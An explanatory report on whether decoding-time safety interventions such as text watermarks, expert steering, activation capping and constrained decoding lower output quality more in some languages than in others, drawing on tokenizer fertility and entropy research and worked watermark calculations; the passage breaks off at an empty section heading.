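# Do decoding-time safety interventions cost some languages more quality than others?

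## What decoding-time interventions are and what an unequal cost means

A decoding-time intervention changes how a language model produces text during generation, without changing the trained model itself. Developers use such interventions to mark text as machine-made, to steer a model away from abuse and dangerous advice, or to keep its output within a permitted format. They need no retraining, so they are easy to adopt and to switch off. However, they often add computation and make the output less useful, according to the overview of such methods in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026).

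Researchers usually measure this loss of quality in English. Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* that evaluations of text watermarks have almost exclusively used English prompts and output. A watermark that does no visible harm to an English paragraph might still harm a Hindi or Turkish one, and the same may be true of other interventions.

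### How a model chooses the next token

A large language model produces text one token at a time. A token can be a word, part of a word, a character or a single byte. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, describes generation as a loop. The model takes in the text so far and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. The system uses those probabilities to pick one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

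For a token k with logit z_k, softmax gives the probability

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_i exp(z_i),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the text so far is "My new neighbour is very" and the vocabulary contains only four tokens: "kind" with a logit of 2, "quiet" and "loud" with 1 each, and "stupid" with 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 13.83. Dividing each by the total gives "kind" a probability of 53%, "quiet" and "loud" 20% each, and "stupid" 7%. Only the differences between logits matter, since adding the same number to all four would leave the probabilities where they were.

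The simplest way to pick a token is always to take the most probable one, here "kind". Jurafsky and Martin call this greedy decoding and note that it yields generic, repetitive text. Most systems instead use sampling, which draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "stupid" would come up about one time in fourteen. Plain sampling can produce odd sentences, because a real vocabulary holds tens of thousands of tokens and the many improbable ones together have a significant share of the probability. A setting called temperature offers a compromise. The system divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, "kind" rises to 78% and "stupid" drops to 1%; at 2, they are at 39% and 14%.

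Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step. A change to one choice can therefore alter every probability after it.

### Where each intervention acts

The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) defines decoding algorithms broadly, as methods that modify logits or probabilities to guide the text, which includes temperature. Unlike temperature, the interventions that matter for safety favour or suppress particular tokens or kinds of content. The table shows how three of them change the example, in per cent.

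| Next token | No intervention | Watermark | Expert steering | Constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kind | 53 | 20 | 57 | 58 |
| quiet | 20 | 53 | 21 | 21 |
| loud | 20 | 7 | 21 | 21 |
| stupid | 7 | 20 | 1 | 0 |

The watermark column follows the design introduced in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023). At each step the previous token seeds a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list. The system adds a constant to the logit of every green token and then samples as usual. Anyone who knows the seeding rule can later rebuild the lists and count the green tokens in a text. Human writers use green tokens only as often as expected by chance, so a large surplus suggests that a machine wrote the text. In the example the constant is 2, and "quiet" and "stupid" happen to be green. Some other watermarks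 work at the sampling step instead and leave the next-token probabilities unchanged when averaged over many secret keys. Nemecek and colleagues place SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's watermark, in that group.

The watermark has made the insult almost three times as likely. This can happen when the watermark is working as designed, because the green list is random and takes no account of meaning. A watermark helps establish a text's provenance, or where it came from, but does not make an answer harmless. Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) says the technique helps identify AI-generated text but "isn't built to directly stop motivated adversaries". Provenance is now a legal matter in the European Union, where the AI Act's marking and labelling duties took effect on 2 August 2026, with a transitional period until 2 December for systems already on the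 market, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The code is voluntary and, according to the news-industry standards body IPTC, lists imperceptible watermarking and digitally signed metadata as ways for providers to mark content.

Expert steering is meant to produce harmless content. The method in *DExperts* (2021) runs two helper models next to the main one, an "expert" that tends to produce acceptable text and an "anti-expert" that tends to produce toxic text. At every step, the system subtracts the anti-expert's logits from the expert's, multiplies the difference by a chosen strength and adds the result to the main model's logits. For example, if the expert gives "stupid" a logit of 0, the anti-expert gives it 2 and the two agree on every other token, then at strength 1 the main model's logit for "stupid" falls from 0 to −2, and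 its probability falls from 7% to 1%.

The quality of the text depends on the helper models. One variant of DExperts kept the toxic anti-expert but replaced the expert with the unmodified main model. Its output had a perplexity of 52.0, compared with 32.4 for the full method with large helpers. (Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts a text, and lower values usually mean more fluent text.) *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) identifies good multilingual experts as a bottleneck for this kind of steering. Languages without good helper models might therefore get worse text, weaker protection, or both, but the English result alone isn't enough to show that.

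Activation steering acts before the network computes any logits. The network processes its input through a stack of layers, and the numbers it computes on the way to the logits are its activations. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to choose a concept, find a direction in the activations that corresponds to it, and add a vector along that direction at particular layers during generation. In the neighbour example, steering could change the logit of "stupid" only indirectly, because the later layers compute the logits from the altered activations. All four logits may change, by amounts that are hard to predict from the vector alone, so the table has no column for steering.

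Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) describe one such direction in *The Assistant Axis*. They took the difference between a model's average activations when it answered as its usual helpful assistant and when it played other characters. Pushing activations towards the assistant end reinforced helpful and harmless behaviour. They also tried a conditional version, activation capping, which corrects activations only when they fall outside a normal range along this axis.

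Constrained decoding sets the probability of disallowed tokens to zero and divides what they had among the remaining tokens in proportion to their existing probabilities. If "stupid" is on a list of banned words, its 7% goes to the other three tokens. Developers also use the method to guarantee that output follows a machine-readable format, or to force prescribed terms into a translation. Quality can fall even when the rule removes only invalid tokens. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025), a test suite for formatted output, grants that in principle it should not, but gives a hypothetical example in which a model is about to write "89,000" in a field that accepts only digits. The constraint blocks the comma and the model writes another zero in its place, producing 890000, which is valid but ten times too large.

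### Quality cost, baseline gap and unequal effectiveness

The quality cost of an intervention in a language is the quality lost when someone switches the intervention on and changes nothing else:

cost = quality without the intervention − quality with it.

In an invented example, a watermark lowers the quality score of English text from 90 to 88 and that of Hindi text from 70 to 65, on a scale from 0 to 100. The baseline gap is the 20-point difference between the two languages without the watermark. The quality cost is 2 points for English and 5 for Hindi, so the watermark widens the gap to 23 points. If Hindi had fallen only to 68, the costs would have been equal in points and the gap would have stayed at 20. Those costs would still have been unequal as percentages, because 2 points is 2.2% of the original English score and 2.9% of the Hindi one.

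Baseline gaps between languages are well known. When it announced partnerships across India, Anthropic wrote that AI models still perform better in English than in other languages. An earlier edition of the table in Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, as a percentage of the same model's English score. Depending on the model, Hindi reached between 80.1% and 96.7%, and Yoruba between 46.1% and 78.9%. These figures compare each language with English rather than the same language with and without an intervention, so they don't measure how much an intervention reduces quality.

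The cost can also be negative for some languages, meaning that the intervention improves quality in them. *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* (2026) applied activation steering at one fixed strength in several languages, to improve summaries rather than safety. Arabic and Korean summaries got much better, while Georgian ones got worse.

Unequal effectiveness is separate from unequal quality loss. If a detector catches 98 of 100 watermarked English texts and 75 of 100 Hindi ones, Hindi readers have less protection against unlabelled machine text, even if readers find both sets as good as unwatermarked text. *Who Gets Flagged?* (2026) warns of such differences because a detector adds up evidence token by token, and the same content breaks into different tokens in English, Chinese and Arabic.

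An intervention can do less damage to quality where it is less effective. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' watermark, for example, changes few token choices in very predictable text, so it does little damage, but the detector needs a longer passage to find it. A language may therefore lose little quality because the safety measure hardly works in it, and comparing quality loss across languages means little without also comparing effectiveness.

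### The argument for unequal costs

Most combinations of language, model and intervention have never had a test. The general case for expecting unequal costs rests on four premises:

1. The effect of an intervention at one step depends on the next-token probabilities at that step.
2. Those probabilities, and the number of steps per sentence, differ between languages.
3. The differences do not cancel over a whole text.
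4. What remains reaches readers as worse text.

For interventions on logits, the first premise follows almost entirely from arithmetic. In the neighbour example, the watermark cut the probability of "kind" from 53% to 20%. If the logit of "kind" had been 8 instead of 2, the same watermark would have cut its probability from 99.8% to 99.0%. The premise is less straightforward for activation steering, because the effect also depends on the activations before steering, and different internal states can produce identical probabilities.

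The second premise concerns fertility (the number of tokens a tokenizer uses for a sentence with a given meaning) and per-token entropy (the model's uncertainty about its next token). Both can be measured directly.

The argument depends more on the third premise than it seems to. A language that needs twice as many tokens for a sentence gives a watermark twice as many chances to interfere. But each token may be easier to predict, so each interference would have less effect and the total could be about the same as in English. The total could also be higher, because an odd choice early in a sentence affects everything that follows. Calculations for single steps are not enough to determine which outcome occurs.

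As for the fourth premise, a shift in probabilities does not by itself make a text worse for its reader. Changing a "kind" neighbour to a "quiet" one may leave a story just as good, but changing 89000 to 890000 misinforms the reader. Many automatic scores measure how far a text has moved from its original version, which only approximates what a reader would notice.

The conclusion could be true even if the argument is wrong, because an intervention may treat languages unequally for reasons unrelated to entropy or tokenization. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) computed where one model's ordinary state lies along the assistant axis in 31 languages and compared those positions with a cap calibrated on English. English lay on the safe side of the cap, where capping changes nothing. The other 30 languages lay on the far side,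 with most of the low-resource ones (those with little training text) farthest out, so the cap would alter the model's ordinary state in every language except English. Yoo and colleagues did not test whether this would lower the quality of the text.

As of December 2026, the evidence is good for watermarks, partial for steering and very thin for constrained decoding. Watermark studies have directly compared quality across languages. The most important is the eleven-language audit by Nemecek and colleagues, in which English never had the worst quality result. The findings on steering are mixed. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that vectors scaled for high-resource languages can make output in low-resource ones collapse. In *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), steering restored refusals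 of harmful requests in Hausa, Igbo, Igala and Yoruba and lowered MMLU scores by less than 0.35 percentage points, though a multiple-choice score is a poor guide to the fluency of prose. In *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu* (2026), a project on machine translation into an Amazonian language, constrained decoding that forced prescribed terms into the output raised the share of translations stuck in repetition loops from 1.7% to between 6.0% and 8.2%, but the experiment had no second language for comparison.

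## How languages differ in information per syllable and per token

The second premise of the argument that some languages lose more quality is that next-token probabilities and the number of tokens per sentence differ between languages. Linguists have long studied a related question in speech, namely how much information a syllable carries in different languages and whether people talk faster when syllables carry less. Their results can't settle whether the premise is true, because a language model writes tokens rather than syllables and takes far more context into account. They do show how much the measured difference between languages depends on the unit.

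### Information in speech

Information here is measured by surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of an event's probability. An event with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/16 has a surprisal of 4 bits. Entropy is the average surprisal over everything that could come next. It measures unpredictability rather than meaning, so a string of random syllables has high entropy.

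Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, estimated the information per syllable in 17 languages from nine families. They converted large collections of written text into syllables and counted how often each syllable followed each other one within a word. The information density (ID) of a language is then

ID = −Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / p(x)],

where p(x, y) is the share of syllable pairs in which y follows x, and p(x, y)/p(x) is the probability of y once x has occurred. In words, it is the average surprisal of a syllable for someone who knows only the syllable before it. The results ranged from 4.8 bits for Basque to 8.0 bits for Vietnamese.

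To measure speed, the researchers recorded 170 native speakers reading aloud from a set of 15 short texts with the same content in every language. They divided the number of syllables by the reading time, leaving out pauses longer than 150 milliseconds, and got an average of 6.63 syllables a second. Multiplying each reading's speed by the information density of the language gave an average of 39.15 bits a second, with a standard deviation of 5.10.

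People spoke faster in the languages with less information per syllable (correlation −0.71). At exactly 39 bits a second, a Basque speaker would produce about eight syllables a second and a Vietnamese speaker about five. The differences in speed and in information per syllable only partly cancel out. The standard deviation was 17.3% of the average for speaking speed and 13.0% for information rate, so 39 bits a second is the middle of a fairly wide range. François Pellegrino and colleagues had already found the trade-off among seven languages in *A cross-language perspective on speech information rate* (2011), and concluded that it does not necessarily lead to a constant rate.

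The review *Do different languages really convey information at the same rate?* points out that the finding might mean only that people speak more slowly when their language has more syllables to choose from. Japanese has a few hundred distinct syllables and English has almost 7,000, and a language with more syllables will usually have more entropy per syllable. The review also notes that the sample has no Niger-Congo or Afro-Asiatic languages, which leaves out Yoruba, Swahili and Arabic, and that entropy describes signals rather than messages. Coupé and colleagues did check their measure against meaning by comparing how many syllables each language needed for the same 15 texts. The languages that needed fewer tended to have a higher information density (the correlation was 0.91).

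Context matters more for this question. The estimate of 39 bits a second assumes a listener who remembers only the previous syllable. Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, gave a language model up to 128 tokens of preceding conversation and calculated the surprisal of each word spoken. Spontaneous English carried about 4 bits a word and 13 bits a second, a third of the earlier average. For example, "protein" is a fairly rare word, but it is hardly surprising after "people need to eat more fish, which provides healthy". More than a tenth of all words carried less than half a bit.

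The 13-bit figure covers only English, so it doesn't show whether the 17 languages would still have similar rates with a longer context. They might not, because many languages mark the same fact more than once, for example by showing the plural on both the subject and the verb. A listener who remembers the subject can predict the verb ending, but counting neighbouring syllables within a word doesn't capture this.

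Even if all languages conveyed information at the same rate per second, that would not carry over to text generation. Speakers can compensate for uninformative syllables by speeding up, but a watermark or filter acts once per token, however quickly a person could say that token. Whether languages appear to differ can also depend on the unit of measurement. Japanese speakers are among the fastest in Coupé and colleagues' sample in syllables per second, but Osser and Peng found no statistical difference between Japanese and English speakers in phonemes (individual speech sounds) per second in 1964, according to *A surprisal–duration trade-off across and within the world's languages* (2021).

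### Information in written text

Research on written text is closer to the problem because it uses language models to measure how predictable each language is. In *Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?*, Cotterell, Mielke and colleagues (2018) trained small models from scratch on European Parliament proceedings in 21 languages, then measured the surprisal of new sentences that were translations of one another.

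Measuring bits per character makes languages with longer spellings look easier to model. Czech speakers write "puč" where Germans write "Putsch". If a model assigns the two words the same probability, German looks twice as easy per character because the same number of bits is spread over six letters instead of three. Cotterell and colleagues avoided this by dividing the total bits for every language by the number of characters in the English version of the text.

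With their better model, English took 0.85 bits per English character, German 1.04 and Hungarian 1.09. Languages with more inflection (more forms of the same word) were generally harder, with a rank correlation of 0.59. When the researchers replaced every word with its dictionary form, the correlation disappeared. Finnish had been harder than English, at 1.05 bits, but without its endings it became easier, at 0.79 bits against 0.83 for English. The experiment could not determine whether the endings carry extra information or the models failed to learn endings that were predictable in principle.

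A year later, much of the same team failed to reproduce the link with inflection. *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?* (Mielke, Cotterell and colleagues, 2019) used better models and added Bible translations, for a total of 69 languages. Finnish was much easier to model than in the earlier study. For models that used subword tokens, the best predictor of difficulty was the number of different words in the training text, though this may only be because a Bible is too short to teach a model a large vocabulary. German was the hardest of the parliamentary languages for both subword and character models, but almost all the others ranked differently between the two, so part of a language's apparent difficulty depends on how the model divides up the text.

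Larger comparisons disagree about whether languages are equally complex overall. Koplenig, Wolfer and Meyer (2023), in *A large quantitative analysis of written language*, trained a model on documents in 2,069 languages and found that a language that was harder to predict in one collection of texts tended to be harder in others too, which is evidence of consistent differences between languages. A meta-analysis, *Complexity trade-offs and equi-complexity in natural languages*, largely supports equal complexity across 44 languages. Finnish and Turkish score higher on word structure and lower on syntax, while Chinese and Hindi show the reverse. Both results could be right, since the meta-analysis combines different kinds of complexity and Koplenig and colleagues measured only predictability.

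The amount of training text may explain much of the remaining difference. The same content takes more bytes in some languages than in others, and this ratio is called the byte premium. Two files of the same size in different languages can therefore hold different amounts of content. *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* (Arnett and Bergen, 2024) compared agglutinative languages such as Turkish, which build words from chains of endings, with fusional languages such as English. Models did worse on the agglutinative ones. The gap shrank most in models whose training data had been scaled by the byte premium, so that a language needing three times as many bytes as English got three times as many. Arnett and Bergen also found some evidence that tokenization quality played a part. They concluded that no language is harder for a model to learn because of its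 word structure.

That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (2025) reports a p-value of 7.7% for the gap between the two groups in the scaled comparison. This is above the usual 5% threshold, but it does not prove that the groups are equal. The paper also argues that characters, tokens and words are all unreliable measures of dataset size, because word structure and tokenization affect all three. Still, if data and tokenization explain even half of the gap, a ranking of languages from one model may not hold for another.

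### Three meanings of entropy

The entropy of a language, a model's prediction error and a model's own uncertainty are easy to confuse, partly because all three are measured in bits. Suppose at some point in a text, half of native speakers would write "tea" next and half would write "coffee". The entropy of the language at that point is 1 bit, regardless of what a model predicts. The table shows two invented models at the same point, treating each word as one token.

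| | Confident model | Unsure model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "tea" | 90% | 25% |
| Probability of "coffee" | 10% | 25% |
| Eight other words, equally likely | 0% in total | 50% in total |
| Prediction error on human text | 1.74 bits | 2.00 bits |
| Per-token entropy | 0.47 bits | 3.00 bits |

Prediction error is the average surprisal of the words people write. For the confident model, "tea" has a surprisal of 0.15 bits and "coffee" 3.32 bits. People write each half the time, so the model's prediction error is 1.74 bits. Per-token entropy weights the same two surprisals by the model's probabilities, 90% and 10%, which gives 0.47 bits. The two models have about the same prediction error, but one has more than six times the per-token entropy of the other.

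Coupé and colleagues estimated the entropy of languages using very little context. Cotterell and colleagues measured prediction error, as did Mielke and colleagues, who noted that a translated sentence could have higher surprisal because it contains more information or because the model predicts it less well. They suspected that imperfect models explained much of the difference.

The effect of a decoding-time intervention depends on per-token entropy, since what a person would have written plays no part in generation. Some researchers explain watermark damage using surprisal on human text, but this is only a proxy for entropy and can be misleading for languages with little training text. Surprisal would be high whether a badly trained model was unsure or confidently wrong. An unsure model, like the one in the table, spreads its probability over many poor options, which leaves a watermark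 a lot of room to change the choice. If the model was confidently wrong, the watermark would change little.

Per-token entropy also depends on decoding settings such as temperature. In the earlier example of the new neighbour, lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the entropy from about 1.7 bits to 1.1. A comparison between languages has to hold such settings fixed.

### The same sentence in 30 tokens or 60

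Tokenization changes per-token entropy in a way that simple arithmetic can describe. According to the chain rule of information theory, the uncertainty about a whole sequence equals the sum of the uncertainties at each step, given everything before it:

H(T₁, …, Tₙ) = H(T₁) + H(T₂ | T₁) + … + H(Tₙ | T₁, …, Tₙ₋₁).

Suppose a model's total uncertainty about a sentence is 120 bits. If the tokenizer divides the sentence into 30 tokens, the average is 4 bits per token, which is like choosing among 16 equally likely options each time. If it divides the same sentence into 60 tokens, the total is still 120 bits, but the average falls to 2 bits per token, like choosing among four. An intervention that acts at each token therefore has twice as many chances to act, but each token is more predictable on average.

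As with tokens, if a language takes more words to convey a message, each word conveys less of it. In *Information density as a predictor of communication dynamics*, Lupyan, Contreras Kallens and Dale discuss a study by Aceves and Evans that measured information density in translations of the same texts into hundreds of languages. The measure was almost a restatement of the word count, with a correlation above 0.9.

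The example assumes that the total stays at 120 bits, but in real translations it can differ. English grammar almost always requires speakers to mark whether a noun is singular or plural, but doesn't require them to indicate how they know what they are saying. Other languages have different requirements, so a faithful translation may have to add information or leave some out. A model may also be worse at predicting small fragments of words than whole words, in which case the total rises with the number of tokens.

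The average uncertainty per token also doesn't show how that uncertainty is distributed across tokens. Suppose a model is choosing among 16 equally likely words, each of which the tokenizer splits into two tokens. If the first token narrows the choice to four words and the second settles it, each token has 2 bits of uncertainty. If all 16 words begin with different tokens, the first token has 4 bits and the second has none. Both cases average 2 bits per token, but in the second case a watermark has as much freedom at the first token as it would have had with the unsplit word, and almost none at the next. Knowing that a language's fertility has doubled is therefore not enough to predict how much an intervention will change, even if we also know the total number of bits.

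### How much tokenizers differ

Most tokenizers begin with single characters or bytes and merge sequences that occur often in a sample of text. Common English words usually end up as one token. A word in a language that was rare in the sample may be split into many tokens, at worst one per byte. A Japanese character takes three bytes in the standard encoding, so it can become three tokens.

The best-known measurements come from *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa, Torr and Bibi, 2023), which compared translations of the same text and found that their lengths in tokens differed by a factor of up to 15. Comparing translations is the right way to measure fertility in the sense that matters here, but the tokenizers tested are now old.

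*TokLens* (Chiu, 2026) compared 24 tokenizers from 2019 to 2025 on Wikipedia articles in 15 languages. The articles were not translations of one another. The table shows some of the results as tokens per character relative to English, where a value of 2 means twice as many.

| Language | GPT-2 (2019) | Llama 2 (2023) | DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | Qwen3 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
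| Vietnamese | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Turkish | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Arabic | 6.1 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Hindi | 6.4 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 3.9 |

The gaps have mostly narrowed, but Hindi still takes almost four times as many tokens per character as English with the Qwen3 tokenizer, a slightly larger gap than with Llama 2. The gap for Turkish has narrowed only a little, even though Turkish uses the Latin alphabet.

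These numbers are rough, and some others in the paper cannot be right. A Cyrillic letter takes two bytes, so a byte-level tokenizer needs at most two tokens for it. English text in the study averages 4.3 to 5.2 characters per token, so the ratio for Russian cannot exceed about 10, but the paper gives 14.9 for GPT-2. It also gives two values for Qwen2.5 on Chinese, 1.1 in the text and 2.4 in the chart. The direction of the trend is believable, but the numbers are not precise enough to distinguish 2.3 from 2.2.

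Ratios per character also differ from ratios per sentence of the same meaning, because one Chinese character carries more content than one Latin letter. Comparing characters therefore exaggerates how much longer a Chinese sentence becomes. Comparing words can be even more misleading. Chiu reports that GPT-2 produced 56 times as many tokens per word in Japanese as in English, but the software identifies words by splitting text at spaces. Japanese normally has no spaces between words, so an entire phrase can be counted as one word.

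Fertility is also hard to separate from resource level. On a multilingual version of a knowledge and reasoning test, models did better in languages where the tokenizer kept more words as single tokens. Chiu warns that the composition of the training data may explain part of this. Developers who include a lot of text in a language will often get both a better tokenizer and a better model for it.

### One language in two scripts

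Hindi and English differ in script, grammar and vocabulary, so a gap in token counts between them could come from any of the three. Dixit and Dixit (2026), in *The Script Tax*, tried to isolate the script by writing the same sentences in two ways. The tokenizers of two older multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, used 2.10 to 2.35 tokens per word for one version and 6.73 to 6.85 for the other, about three times as many. If the sentences really were the same, the language itself cannot explain the difference.

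The study also measured how well the models predicted the text. Dixit and Dixit note that error per token can look deceptively low when a tokenizer produces many small pieces, because each piece is easy to guess. They therefore measured error per character, which was higher for the script with more tokens, by 19.7% for mBERT and 47.1% for XLM-R.

A 47% increase would bring the 120-bit sentence to about 176 bits. If the number of tokens tripled from 30 to 90, the average would still fall from 4 bits per token to about 2. A change of script could therefore make the whole sentence harder to predict but each token easier. This is only an illustration, since the study measured prediction error, not per-token entropy.

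The experiment has serious weaknesses. The paper never names the language or the scripts. Converting sentences to the other script and back produced a character error rate of 0.31, or roughly 31 corrections for every 100 characters. The two versions may therefore have differed in more than their script, and garbled words could break into extra tokens.

The prediction errors are also strangely high, at 8 to 18 bits per character. The models that Cotterell and colleagues trained in 2018 needed about 1 bit per English character, and an uncompressed text file uses 8 bits per English letter. Both tested models were built to fill in missing words rather than write text from left to right, which further weakens the comparison with generation. The token counts are more useful because they don't depend on a model's predictions.

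### Measuring uncertainty during generation

The evidence for the second premise is stronger for token counts than for probabilities. Counting the tokens in a set of translated sentences requires only a tokenizer. Comparing per-token entropy requires the model's full probabilities at every step, and the studies above did not make that comparison with a model that people use to write text.

The calculation is straightforward, and Bergey and DeDeo did a version of it for English conversation. They calculated the surprisal of each word a speaker chose, and also the average surprisal over all possible next words, weighted by the model's probabilities. That average is the model's entropy, although they calculated it on transcripts of people's speech rather than on text the model generated.

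To compare languages, a researcher could give one multilingual model the same requests in English, Hindi and Turkish, keep the temperature fixed and record the entropy at each token. The answers would have to convey similar content, or a difference in content could be mistaken for a difference between languages. Reporting both the total entropy per sentence and the average per token would show whether token count could explain a gap. If the Hindi total matched the English one and only the average was lower, Hindi's higher token count would be enough to explain the gap. If the totals also differed, there would have to be another cause, perhaps what the grammar requires or how well the model has learned the language.

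## What a watermark does to predictable and unpredictable tokens

We can calculate what a watermark does to any given set of next-token probabilities, even for languages in which nobody has measured per-token entropy. We can therefore test two premises of the argument that some languages lose more quality than others. The first is that an intervention's effect at one step depends on the probabilities at that step, and the second is that the differences do not cancel out over a whole text. Watermarks suit these calculations because their rules are short and public.

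### The green-list rule

The green-list watermark of Kirchenbauer and colleagues has two settings. The green share γ is the fraction of the vocabulary on the green list, and the bias δ is the constant added to green logits. A larger δ makes the watermark easier to detect but changes the text more. The examples here use γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, a combination that the inventors tested.

The effect at a given step depends on how much probability the green tokens hold, which can be far more or less than half. Call this probability g. Adding δ to a logit multiplies the token's exponential by e^δ, so the combined weight of the green tokens rises from g to g·e^δ, while the red tokens keep their weight of 1 − g. Dividing by the new total gives the new green probability:

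g′ = g·e^δ / (1 + g(e^δ − 1)).

In the earlier new-neighbour example, the green words "quiet" and "stupid" had a combined probability of 27%. With δ = 2, e^δ is 7.39 and the formula raises that probability to 73%. If every plausible token has the same colour, g is close to 0 or 1 and almost nothing changes. Gu, Du and Grundy (2026) point out in *SSG* that this happens often in predictable text. When only m tokens are plausible, they all land on the same list with probability 2^(1−m), which is half the time for two tokens.

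Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a stricter rule that bans red tokens. "Obama" almost always follows "Barack" in many collections of text, but the ban would exclude it whenever it was red. A bias has less effect here, because a token with a probability near 1 usually remains much more likely than any alternative.

### How far the probabilities move

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a new set of probabilities has moved from an old one. It takes the logarithm of each token's new probability divided by its old one, then averages these logarithms using the new probabilities as weights. It is zero if nothing has changed. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

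The green-list rule multiplies every green probability by one factor and every red probability by another, so the average reduces to

KL = δg′ − ln(1 + g(e^δ − 1)).

The same number is also the average evidence for the watermark that one token gives a detector with both sets of probabilities. This explains why the watermark is harder to detect in very predictable text.

| Situation, with δ = 2 | Green probability before | Green probability after | KL divergence (nats) |
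|---|---|---|---|
| Open choice, half the probability is green | 50% | 88.1% | 0.328 |
| One green token at 99%, the rest red | 99% | 99.9% | 0.006 |
| One red token at 99%, the rest green | 1% | 6.9% | 0.077 |

A token at 99% probability is as likely to be red as green, so the shift for a near-certain token averages 0.041 nats, about an eighth of the shift for the open choice. The first premise therefore holds for this watermark, and the effect also appears in real text. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated 200-token passages from English news prompts with a small model, an average of 159.5 tokens, or 80%, were green. The formula would predict 88% if every token had been an even split between the colours.

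A large shift can be harmless. Kirchenbauer and colleagues note that perplexity does not change when all tokens are equally likely or when one token has all the probability. The damage occurs between these extremes, where the watermark can promote a token to which the model assigns a lower probability.

### Thirty tokens or sixty

One tokenizer divides the earlier sentence, with its 120 bits of uncertainty, into 30 tokens, each an open choice among 16 equally likely words. A second tokenizer splits every word into two pieces. The first piece determines the word, and the model gives the correct second piece a probability of 99%, as it might for "tal" after "hospi". The sentence now has 30 open choices and 30 nearly certain pieces.

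KL divergence, like entropy, adds up over a text. If half the probability is green at each open choice, the total shift for the first tokenizer is 30 × 0.328, or 9.8 nats. The near-certain pieces add 30 × 0.041, which brings the total for the second tokenizer to 11.1 nats, only 13% more for twice as many tokens.

The increase would be larger if the uncertainty were spread evenly. If each of the 60 pieces were a choice among four equally likely options, the total would still be 120 bits. After accounting for the chance that most or all of the four options have the same colour, the average shift would be 0.279 nats per piece and 16.8 nats for the sentence, about 70% more than with 30 tokens. The differences between languages may therefore cancel almost completely or hardly at all, depending on where in a word the uncertainty lies.

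The watermark raises the average number of wrong pieces in the sentence from 0.30 to 1.06. Each near-certain piece is wrong 1% of the time without a watermark. With one, the chance of a wrong piece is 0.14% if the correct piece is green and 6.9% if it is red, an average of 3.5%. Broken words would then appear in most sentences, up from roughly one in four. The version with 30 whole words has no broken words, because every option at each step is a complete and acceptable word.

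Measured by total shift, a language whose tokenizer splits words this way is only slightly worse off than English, but measured by wrong pieces, all the harm falls on that language. Perplexity reflects the wrong pieces, because the average surprisal of the open choices stays the same while that of the near-certain pieces rises from 0.06 to 0.17 nats if there is only one wrong alternative. A study that compares the overall wording of texts with and without a watermark could therefore miss a difference that a count of misspellings would reveal.

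The figure of 1.06 depends on how sure the model is of each piece and how the remaining probability is divided between red and green tokens. If the remaining 1% is divided equally, the number of wrong pieces rises only from 0.30 to 0.70. If the model is 99.9% sure of each piece instead of 99%, the number rises from 0.03 to 0.11. In both cases the watermark multiplies a small error rate by between two and four. A language in which the model already makes more spelling mistakes would therefore gain more new ones, even with the same tokenizer efficiency. The calculation leaves out what happens after a wrong piece, when the model may recover or continue into nonsense.

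### Temperature and top-p sampling

These figures are for a temperature of 1 and sampling from the entire vocabulary. Many systems use lower temperatures and discard unlikely tokens, and either can change the result completely.

A temperature of 0.5 raises the correct piece's probability from 99% to 99.99% if only one other piece is possible. If the system adds the bias after adjusting for temperature, the expected number of wrong pieces rises only from 0.003 to about 0.01. If it adds the bias first, dividing by 0.5 doubles the bias too, so δ = 2 has the same effect as δ = 4 added afterward.

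In top-p sampling, the system keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold p, discards the others and rescales the remaining probabilities. Whether a watermark harms split words can depend on whether the system adds it before or after this truncation. Suppose p is 0.95. If the system truncates first, only the 99% piece remains, and no bias can make the system choose a wrong one. If the system adds the watermark first and the correct piece is red, that piece's probability falls to 93.1%, which is below the threshold, so the filter also keeps the most likely wrong piece. With a single wrong alternative, the expected number of wrong pieces rises from zero without the watermark to 1.04 with it.

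A top-p threshold close to 1 gives little protection. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (Tsur, Long and colleagues, 2025) applies top-p filtering before its watermarks, with a threshold such as 0.999, mainly to save computation. In the example, such a filter would keep nearly all of the wrong 1%. Unlikely tokens are also a danger without a watermark. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) reports tests of 29 models in which sampling methods that allowed such tokens failed at high temperatures.

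### How predictable real tokens are

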